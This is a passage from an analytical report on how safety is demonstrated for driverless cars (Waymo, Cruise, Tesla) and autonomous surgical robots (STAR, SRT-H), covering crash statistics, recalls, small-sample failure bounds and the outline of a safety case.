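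Claims about unknown hazards are even harder to support. Waymo tracks how often it discovers new kinds of situation that could cause serious injury, which is the right thing to measure. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate uses this kind of data to estimate the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind. If engineers have sorted 10,000 serious conflicts into types, and 20 of those types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next conflict will be of a new type is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. The estimate holds only for the streets and seasons in which the cars recorded those conflicts. It also depends on how broadly the engineers define a type. If they count both a man in a wheelchair and a child on a scooter as "pedestrian", they will find very few new types of hazard.

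## What does the road record show so far?

Waymo predicts before each release that its cars will crash less often than human drivers. Its fleet has driven far enough to test that prediction for injuries, though not for deaths. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. Waymo had published no newer data by late November. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

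| City | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
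| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

These rates amount to about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from the benchmark. For serious injuries and deaths together, the count is 3, compared with an expected 58. That gap is too wide to be luck, even with a count as small as 3. The 95 per cent Poisson interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent if the benchmark is right.

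### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates the human rate in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both of their cars count, because the miles of both are in the human total. When a Waymo car collides with a human driver, only the Waymo counts.
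3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 reported crashes stand for 100 real ones.

The last step raises the human crash rate by about 47 per cent, but Waymo's cars compare well even without it. The uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer. Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favourable to its cars.

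The third step matters more for individual cities. Waymo's injury rate varies little, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times that for Phoenix. If San Francisco had the Los Angeles benchmark, the reduction there would be 73 per cent instead of 90. A high benchmark may well be right for a city as dense as San Francisco, but the cities' results differ mainly because their benchmarks do. Crash rates are also higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

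### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash reports that federal rules require from operators of driverless cars with police-recorded crashes in state databases.

The two sets of reports differ in what counts as a crash. In those years an operator had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while many human drivers fail to report much more serious crashes. The researchers first removed duplicates and incidents that took place off public roads or with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes across all operators. They then judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 per cent of these to the police. An airbag deployment was always enough for a crash to qualify, but a complaint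 of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is a matter of opinion, and the researchers had to do it only for the driverless cars. Still, only a large error would overturn the result. Auto Service World reports that the study put the human rate at 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. For Waymo to have matched that total, the researchers would need to have wrongly discarded roughly two out of every three crashes.

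The results varied by city. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo had begun limited operation in Austin only in 2024, and IIHS says the sample was relatively small. Such a small sample can leave wide uncertainty. For example, suppose Waymo had four crashes in Austin where human drivers would have had 3.85. The Poisson interval around four runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from 72 per cent below the human rate to more than two and a half times as high. Waymo's later figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, are favourable, but IIHS has not yet checked them.

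Both sources agree on which kinds of crashes the cars avoid. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

That could be a sign of a car that brakes unexpectedly and so causes crashes without being legally at fault. The IIHS results are reassuring on this point. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

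### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. It says that it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference, and the arithmetic supports this.

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths over 271.3 million miles. But Waymo counts its cars' involvement in crashes, so the benchmark has to do the same. In the United States a fatal crash kills about 1.1 people and involves about 1.5 vehicles. The calculation is then:

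3.0 deaths ÷ 1.1 ≈ 2.7 fatal crashes

2.7 fatal crashes × 1.5 ≈ 4.1 vehicles involved

An average human driver would therefore expect to be involved in about four fatal crashes over that distance, and to cause fewer than three. (The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where speeds are higher, so the right figure for city streets may be lower.)

Two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars had become public by the end of 2025. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another driver then hit him. Waymo counted three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so at most three were fatal, apart from any crashes for which it couldn't obtain a police report.

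| What to count | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement in fatal crashes, using the two known cases | 4.1 | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| The same, if all three of the most serious crashes were fatal | 4.1 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Fatal crashes that the car caused, if there were none | At most 2.7 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

Every interval includes the expected number. With two fatal crashes, the true rate of involvement could be anywhere from 94 per cent below the human rate to 76 per cent above it.

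The bottom row comes closest to showing an improvement. The cars have almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and according to public accounts they caused neither death. But if only crashes that Waymo's cars caused are counted, the same rule must apply to human drivers. A driver exactly as safe as the average human would then have at least a 7 per cent chance of causing no fatal crash over this distance, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Fault is also for courts to decide, and the company has an interest in the answer. Counting every fatal crash the cars were involved in avoids that dispute, but it includes crashes such as the one in San Francisco, which no driver waiting at a red light could have prevented.

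So the record doesn't yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, but it might before long. At the present pace, the fleet will pass 500 million miles in the second half of 2027. Human drivers would be expected to have about 7.5 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's count were still two, the human figure would be just outside the interval for that count.

### Koopman's objections and Waymo's replies

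Philip Koopman has long argued that nobody can yet claim driverless cars save lives, because deaths are rare and the cars have not driven enough miles to show a difference. He also argues that a good average is not enough, just as a clean record does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light. A car could crash less often than human drivers overall and still drive recklessly in some situations, or shift risk from its passengers to people outside it.

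Waymo accepts the point about statistics but argues that a safety technology can be judged in other ways before there are enough deaths to compare. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in each driver's place. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the car doesn't make the mistakes that kill people now, such as speeding or driving drunk. The simulations can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because the original crashes involved only human drivers.

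On the second objection, Waymo agrees that its crash record doesn't show that the cars are "safe enough", and leaves that claim to its safety case. The record partly addresses the worry about shifting risk, because injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians and 86 per cent for cyclists, more than for road users as a whole. But the pedestrian figure covers a broad group, so it can't show whether the cars do as well with a child or a person in a wheelchair. Koopman's point about reckless driving in particular situations is stronger, and Waymo's later trouble with school buses and roadworks supports it.

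### How far the record carries over

The age of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference in injury claims between them and human-driven cars. Waymo's cars are newer than most on the road, and newer cars have better brakes and automatic safety features. To account for this, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's injury claims were 90 per cent lower than those for these newer cars, and 92 per cent lower than those for human-driven cars of all ages.

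Another complaint is that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers injury counts because there are no occupants to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. This reply is convincing, though empty seats may still account for a little of the reduction in injuries.

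Other limits are more serious. The total of 271.3 million miles combines many versions of the software, and Waymo says that dividing it between versions would leave too few miles for useful statistics. The newest version may have driven only a small part of the total. Waymo also chose where the cars drove. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of the five cities gets much snow. A good record in Phoenix gives some reason for optimism about a snowy city such as Toronto, but it doesn't measure how the car brakes on ice.

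Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025 and says it has too few freeway miles to include them in its safety comparison. A crash at 65 mph has nearly five times the energy of one at 30 mph, so the injury rate on city streets is a poor guide to the rate on freeways.

The record also covers only one company, Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS found that other operators did not, so no one can calculate how often their cars crash. They use different sensors, software and procedures, so their cars could be much safer or much more dangerous than Waymo's. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis on some of the same San Francisco streets, with a very different outcome.

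### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about six metres before it stopped. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is usually sensible after a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to do so. The failed assumption was that the roadside is a minimal risk condition after a crash. This holds only if the software has correctly identified what the car hit and where anyone it struck is now.

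Crash statistics would almost certainly not have exposed this fault in time. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the company had between a 5 and a 39 per cent chance of seeing even one. The fault would also not have shown up in the table of results afterwards, because a collision that a human driver started, with one serious injury, counts the same whether or not the driverless car moved again. Engineers could have found the problem much more cheaply by placing a dummy under a stopped car on a test track, but only if someone had thought of that test.

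California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, the agency said, the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise denied this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. Cruise's admission matters for every figure in this section because Waymo and IIHS both start from reports that operators write about their own crashes.

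### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did no harm until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and move off to clear the way. This disproved the assumption that engineers could change the prediction software without affecting a rule that the cars already obeyed. It is also an example of the difficulty with updates that Strigini described, since the miles driven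 before the release were no evidence about the new behaviour.

The fault caused no collisions, so it does not appear in any of Waymo's crash counts. Measuring the behaviour itself was much more effective at revealing the fault and led to a correction, roughly as a safety performance indicator should. Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. The company had installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

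Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company said that it had updated their software. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had by then documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing the street. Waymo said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

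On 12 January 2026 a different safeguard, remote assistance, failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The safety case had treated the assistant as more reliable than the car's own perception, but in this case the car would have done better without the assistant.

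Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo could fairly say that people are bad at this too. Its Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on a recall. But the danger to a child is the same however badly people drive, and a software fault can repeat the mistake across thousands of cars.

It is still unclear whether the correction worked. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to find out, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and police cite only the violations that someone notices.

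### Waymo and freeway construction zones

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures and into construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. The company suspended freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

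Waymo had assumed that its cars could tell when a lane was closed and would stay out of it. Recognising a closed lane is harder than detecting a barrier, because a row of cones can run for a mile and look different at every site. Even if roadworks were excluded from the operational design domain, the car would still have to recognise them to avoid them.

After a software update, Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, starting in Phoenix. By November, three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo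 robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets and filed two more recalls. These cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision and concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals but was still working on the remedy for freeway lanes on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

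The published crash figures could not have revealed the freeway problem, because they leave out freeways and, according to Waymo, these encounters caused no injuries or collisions. Waiting for a crash would also have been dangerous, since the first one might have killed a road worker. The number of closed lanes entered per thousand construction zones would have been more useful for finding the fault and for judging whether the July update had corrected it.

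All of this is consistent with the record on city streets. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported the ban along with the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was still falling. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a serious fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

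### Tesla's robotaxis

Far less is known about Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025. At first, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car and could stop it. Crash data from that period reflect the performance of the software and the employee together, much as Uber's test miles did before the crash in Tempe. The IIHS study covers earlier years, so it does not include Tesla's service.

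Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA, as other companies do, but calculating a crash rate also takes mileage. The federal rules don't require a company to publish its mileage, or how much of it the cars drove without a supervisor. Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the crash descriptions in the reports it filed in 2025. Without them, outsiders can't separate a scrape in a car park from a collision that a human driver would report. In the IIHS study, that step removed more than three-quarters of the crashes. Tesla publishes crash figures for its driver-assistance software, but a human watches the road and takes over when needed, so the figures don't show how safe the car is by itself.

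More recently, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a vehicle designed as a robotaxi, in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times.

A fair comparison on injuries needs far fewer miles than the hundreds of millions Waymo has driven. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so a car as safe as a human driver would have only a 4 per cent chance of driving a million miles there without an injury crash. If Tesla's cars have driven a million miles there with nobody on board to intervene, the company could settle the basic question by publishing the mileage and the crash descriptions.

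## What have autonomous surgical robots been shown to do?

Surgical robots have a much longer record than driverless taxis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first one in 1993. In 2025 surgeons carried out about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). But a da Vinci's instruments copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console, and the robot doesn't choose any movements itself. These procedures are evidence about the surgeon and the robot together, so they can't show how well a robot would operate by itself.

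### The robots that the FDA has cleared

Robots that carry out actions by themselves are much rarer. Lee and colleagues searched 37,981 records for surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and found 49. They sorted them by their own scale of autonomy:

| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon controls every movement | 42 | 86% | 13 |
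| 2: the robot carries out a preprogrammed task | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3: the robot proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out once approved | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | – |

The search ended in December 2023, so the table leaves out anything the FDA has cleared since. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) still relies on the same percentages.

Few of these robots contain learned components. The makers of only two declared machine learning to the FDA, for jobs such as moving the camera, taking measurements and matching the robot's map to the patient's body. The makers of three others advertise machine learning on their websites, but the FDA's summaries don't mention it. So the most autonomous robots in hospitals mostly follow plans, while robots that learn to operate by imitating people are still in laboratories.

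### Cutting to a plan

The autonomous machines already in clinical use have targets that stay still, or that imaging can follow:

| Procedure | What the surgeon does | What the machine does | Why the target is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling bone for a hip or knee implant | Approves a plan based on a scan, then watches | Cuts the bone to shape | Bone keeps its shape |
| Radiosurgery in the brain | Approves the dose and supervises | Delivers the radiation | The skull holds the brain nearly still |
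| Laser eye surgery | Chooses the settings and docks the eye to the laser | Cuts a flap and reshapes the cornea | Docking holds the eye in place |
| Removing prostate tissue with a waterjet | Completes a treatment map | Removes the mapped tissue | Ultrasound shows the organ |
| Harvesting hair follicles | Supervises | Aligns with each follicle and extracts it | The hairs are visible on the surface |

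Lee and colleagues left out radiosurgery because it needs no incision. Scales of surgical autonomy differ, and *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone milling at level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do.

Safety is easier to assure when the target is rigid, as in bone milling. Suppose, for illustration, that the match between the scan and the bone is off by at most 1 mm, that the robot stops if the bone moves by more than 0.5 mm, and that the cutter stays within 0.5 mm of its path. No cut can then be more than 2 mm from the plan, which leaves a comfortable margin if the nearest large nerve is 10 mm away. Engineers can check these three limits with ordinary instruments and blocks of artificial bone, and nobody has to define what bone looks like to a camera. The argument still assumes that the surgeon approved a good plan and that the staff matched the scan to the bone correctly.

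Hair harvesting is easier for a different reason. A mistake usually means losing only one follicle, and a single session provides many trials. The robot still has to track each follicle and adjust, because the scalp is soft and the patient moves. Its maker says it uses AI to do this.

Most surgery inside the body has neither advantage. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* (2021) compares the patient's anatomy to the road, the instrument to the car and the surgical technique to the style of driving. It attributes most of the difficulty to the anatomy. Organs differ between patients, move with breathing, change shape and can look like one another.

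### STAR's bowel suturing

In 2022, researchers reported that a robot called STAR (Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot) had stitched bowel together in keyhole operations on live pigs. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a human approves STAR's plan and the robot then carries it out by itself.

Engineers wrote STAR's planning software rather than training it to stitch by imitating surgeons. The robot located the tissue with a special endoscope and markers that show up in near-infrared light. The markers would help a safety case because they reduce a soft, moving surface to a few points whose positions engineers can measure, but somebody has to put them in the right places.

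The experiment involved four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (2026) reports that STAR placed its needle more consistently than expert surgeons did, and that its stitches were more even in spacing and in the amount of tissue they took. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed only 66 per cent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. At that rate, if stitches were independent, the chance of completing a 20-stitch join without a misplaced stitch would be about one in 4,000. The good final result therefore depended on a person or the system detecting each misplaced stitch and trying again.

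A join with even stitches is probably less likely to leak, but evenness is only indirect evidence about leaks, and four animals are too few to measure a leak rate. If one join in 20 leaked, there would still be an 81 per cent chance that none of the four pigs had a leak.

### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used machine learning, instead of markers and hand-written plans, to train a da Vinci robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct that drains it and cuts the duct. It then clips and cuts the artery in the same way. The procedure has 17 tasks, including the movements back to a starting position.

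The training data came from people steering the robot. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 organs, about 20 hours in total. A surgical resident trained two research assistants, who recorded the demonstrations. To get many demonstrations from each organ, the assistants used clips that did not lock, closed the scissors only partway, and made the real cut only at the end.

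The 18,000 demonstrations varied little in some respects. One assistant recorded about 94 per cent of them, so the robot mostly learned one person's technique. The demonstrations used 34 organs, so they cover the anatomy of only 34 pigs, just as SMIRK's thousands of images show only three figures.

In operation, SRT-H uses two neural networks:

1. Every three seconds, a planning network examines the five most recent images from the endoscope.
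2. It chooses the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also decides whether the robot has gone wrong and, if so, suggests a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
3. A second network receives either the task or the correction, along with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments. It produces about two seconds of movement.
4. The cycle repeats.

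The robot learned to recover from errors from about 5,200 demonstrations in which the assistants deliberately started with an instrument in a bad position and showed how to correct it. Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot recovering. In one, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and the planning network redirects it to one. In another, the applier overshoots and comes back.

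*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, reports that the planning network chose the right task 97 per cent of the time, judged correctly whether to make a correction 95 per cent of the time, and picked the right correction 70 per cent of the time. The network makes about 100 decisions in five minutes, so it would be wrong about the need for a correction in roughly five of them. Such an error matters little if the robot can look again three seconds later and try something else, but an error just before the scissors close could lead to a cut that no later instruction can undo. The researchers say they want the robot to recover from small, non-critical mistakes.

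### What people did for SRT-H

SRT-H's instrument movements can fairly be called "fully autonomous", but people did some of the most important work beforehand. Hansen and colleagues report that, to prepare the organs for training, a person first dissected the tissue until the duct and the artery were both clearly visible. A third robot arm then held the organ upright without moving. During the tests, people also loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would in an operating theatre.

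The dissection matters most to a safety case. A surgeon avoids injuring the main bile duct by identifying each tube before cutting. SRT-H's instructions refer to a "left tube", which Hansen and colleagues say is typically the duct. The people who prepared the organ had therefore done much of the identification for the robot.

Other researchers have automated a different step, separating the gallbladder from the liver. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of their system on pig livers outside the body. The system follows the boundary between the two organs, which is a different task from safely exposing the duct and the artery.

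### Eight operations out of eight

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight of the organs in its test, none of which it had encountered in training. For so few trials the shortcut of 3/n is too rough, so the zero-failure bound has to come from the exact equation. If p is the chance that the robot fails on an organ, then at 95 per cent confidence

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

Eight perfect results are therefore consistent with a robot that fails on almost one organ in three. SRT-H's true failure rate could well be much lower than 31 per cent, but the experiment is too small to tell. A robot that failed on one organ in 12 would have about an even chance of getting through all eight.

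Counting individual tasks makes the sample look larger, since eight organs with 17 tasks each give 136 successes, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 2.2 per cent per task. But the robot has to complete all 17 tasks, and at 2.2 per cent each it would fail at least one on 31 per cent of organs, the same figure as before. The tasks are also not independent, because a duct that is hard to see for the first clip is probably hard to see for the second.

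*EndoRSI* (2026) tested software that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes, with seven attempts in each of six windpipes for each of the main versions. It correctly treated the windpipes, rather than the attempts, as the independent cases. If one version had succeeded in all 42 attempts, the upper bound on its failure rate (at 95 per cent confidence) would have been 7 per cent counting attempts, but 39 per cent counting windpipes.

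Kim and colleagues also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took about 41 per cent longer. The researchers modified the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs. The comparison therefore did not test how well the clips held or whether the cuts were clean.

A later study, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), tested the SRT-H software on three of its tasks with nine more pig organs and compared the results with those from a learned simulator. The success rates were almost identical. In some simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. The simulator ran each trial three times, and a trial counted as a success if most of its six ratings were favourable, so the robot could cut the wrong tube in one of the three runs and the trial could still count as a success.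 That rule may suit checking a simulator against reality, but a safety case would have to count every wrong cut.

The same approach is spreading to other tasks. *SutureBot* (2025) provides 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through tissue and tying a knot, so that researchers can compare learned systems on the same task.

### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues used a machine-learning system to operate on live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits. They trained the system on these recordings, then used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

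The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it grasped and lifted the appendix, approached with the second instrument and cut with an electric current, while the surgeon touched nothing. The three runs lasted 66 seconds in total. In the fourth rabbit, one of the robot's arms started in an awkward position, and a conventional limit on its joints stopped it before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation, and the researchers found no gross abnormality.

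In the successful runs, the robot carried out each of the four phases, but the surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key during the run to signal which phase it was in. Yee and colleagues had trained a network to recognise the phase from the endoscope, but during the operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would. They blame the change to a different endoscope.

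Simple rules also controlled when the current could flow. For example, the instrument's jaws had to be closed, and the software had to request current twice in a row. The jaws were closed in every recorded sample of cutting. Engineers can check rules like these, but the rules don't ensure that the jaws are holding the right tissue.

Yee and colleagues' simulations show how a safety case based on test scores could mislead. As they allowed training to adjust more of the image network, its predictions came closer to what surgeons had done in recordings held back for testing. But the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. Each figure comes from only 16 runs, though the difference is large. The version with the lowest prediction error was the most dangerous one in that comparison.

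The results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 75 per cent if the fourth rabbit counts as a failure, or 63 per cent if it is excluded because the learned software never acted. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and don't claim full autonomy.

In other work on live subjects, the robot had a smaller role. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which software trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete soft-tissue operations. The robot gave a better view than a human assistant, and the surgeons reported a lower workload. A bad view can contribute to an injury, but the surgeon can see that the view is bad and stop.

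No one appears to have published a human trial of a robot that uses machine learning to operate on soft tissue by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* also reports that there have been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

### Bleeding, complications and unusual anatomy

The experiments mostly measured whether the robot finished its task, how precisely it moved and how long it took. Patients would also want to know about complications, but an organ on a laboratory bench can't develop an infection or show whether a clip will slip three days later. The rabbits could have revealed such problems, but four animals are enough to detect only very common ones. A robot that injured the bile duct in 3 per cent of operations, ten times the illustrative rate for surgeons, would still have a 78 per cent chance of completing eight operations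 without an injury.

The experiments on excised organs also did not include bleeding. Kim and colleagues used red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H still performed well although it had not been trained on tissue with that appearance. This is encouraging evidence that it can cope with an unfamiliar colour, but the dye did not test whether it can cope with blood that flows from a cut artery and hides the duct during the operation.

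Unusual anatomy may be the most serious omission, because Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of organs from the training data. These organs had an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If the researchers chose the eight test organs in the same way, the 31 per cent upper bound on the failure rate applies only to ordinary anatomy. In that case, the test could not rule out an overall failure rate of about 38 per cent, which would result if the robot failed on 31 per cent of ordinary organs and on every unusual one. A surgeon who finds such an artery can slow down, dissect further or ask a colleague for help, but SRT-H's training contained no examples of these responses.

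## What would a safety case for an autonomous surgical robot have to show?

Clipping and cutting the cystic duct, the tube that drains the gallbladder, is a short step that ends with an irreversible cut. The step is small enough to outline a whole safety case for it, and SRT-H has done it on pig organs, which provides some evidence.

### The top claim

A workable top claim might be that, in adults having a planned gallbladder removal, the robot causes a serious injury in no more than 3 operations per 1,000, counting complications that appear up to 30 days later. A surgeon would first expose the cystic duct and the nearby artery and mark which is which. The robot would then clip and cut the duct under the surgeon's supervision.

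The numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to defend them. *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that surgical robots, unlike industrial robots, lacked clear standards for what "safe" and "accurate" mean. Most of the claim describes the operational design domain. It leaves out emergency operations and gives the surgeon the hardest job, identifying the tubes.

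*Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (2023) suggests splitting a medical device's safety case in two, using a focused ultrasound machine as its example. The technological case is an argument that the machine works as its requirements specify, and the clinical case is an argument that those requirements lead to safe and effective treatment. For the cystic duct, the technological case might include the claim that every clip closes fully within 1 mm of its planned position, which engineers can test on a bench. The clinical case would include the claim that clips placed in this way do not leak. That can only be tested in patients, because a clip could close fully on an inflamed duct that gives way three days later.

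### What could go wrong

Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, describes SHARD, a checklist of the ways in which an action can go wrong. Applied to the cystic duct, it gives:

| Prompt | What could happen | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A clip does not close fully, and the robot carries on | Bile leaks into the abdomen, perhaps days later |
| Unintended | The scissors close while the robot is moving them into place | Bleeding from the artery or the liver |
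| Too early | The robot cuts before the last clip is on | An open duct |
| Too late | The video lags, and the robot acts on an old image | A cut in the wrong place |
| Wrong value | The robot clips or cuts the main bile duct | A blocked or severed bile duct that needs major repair |

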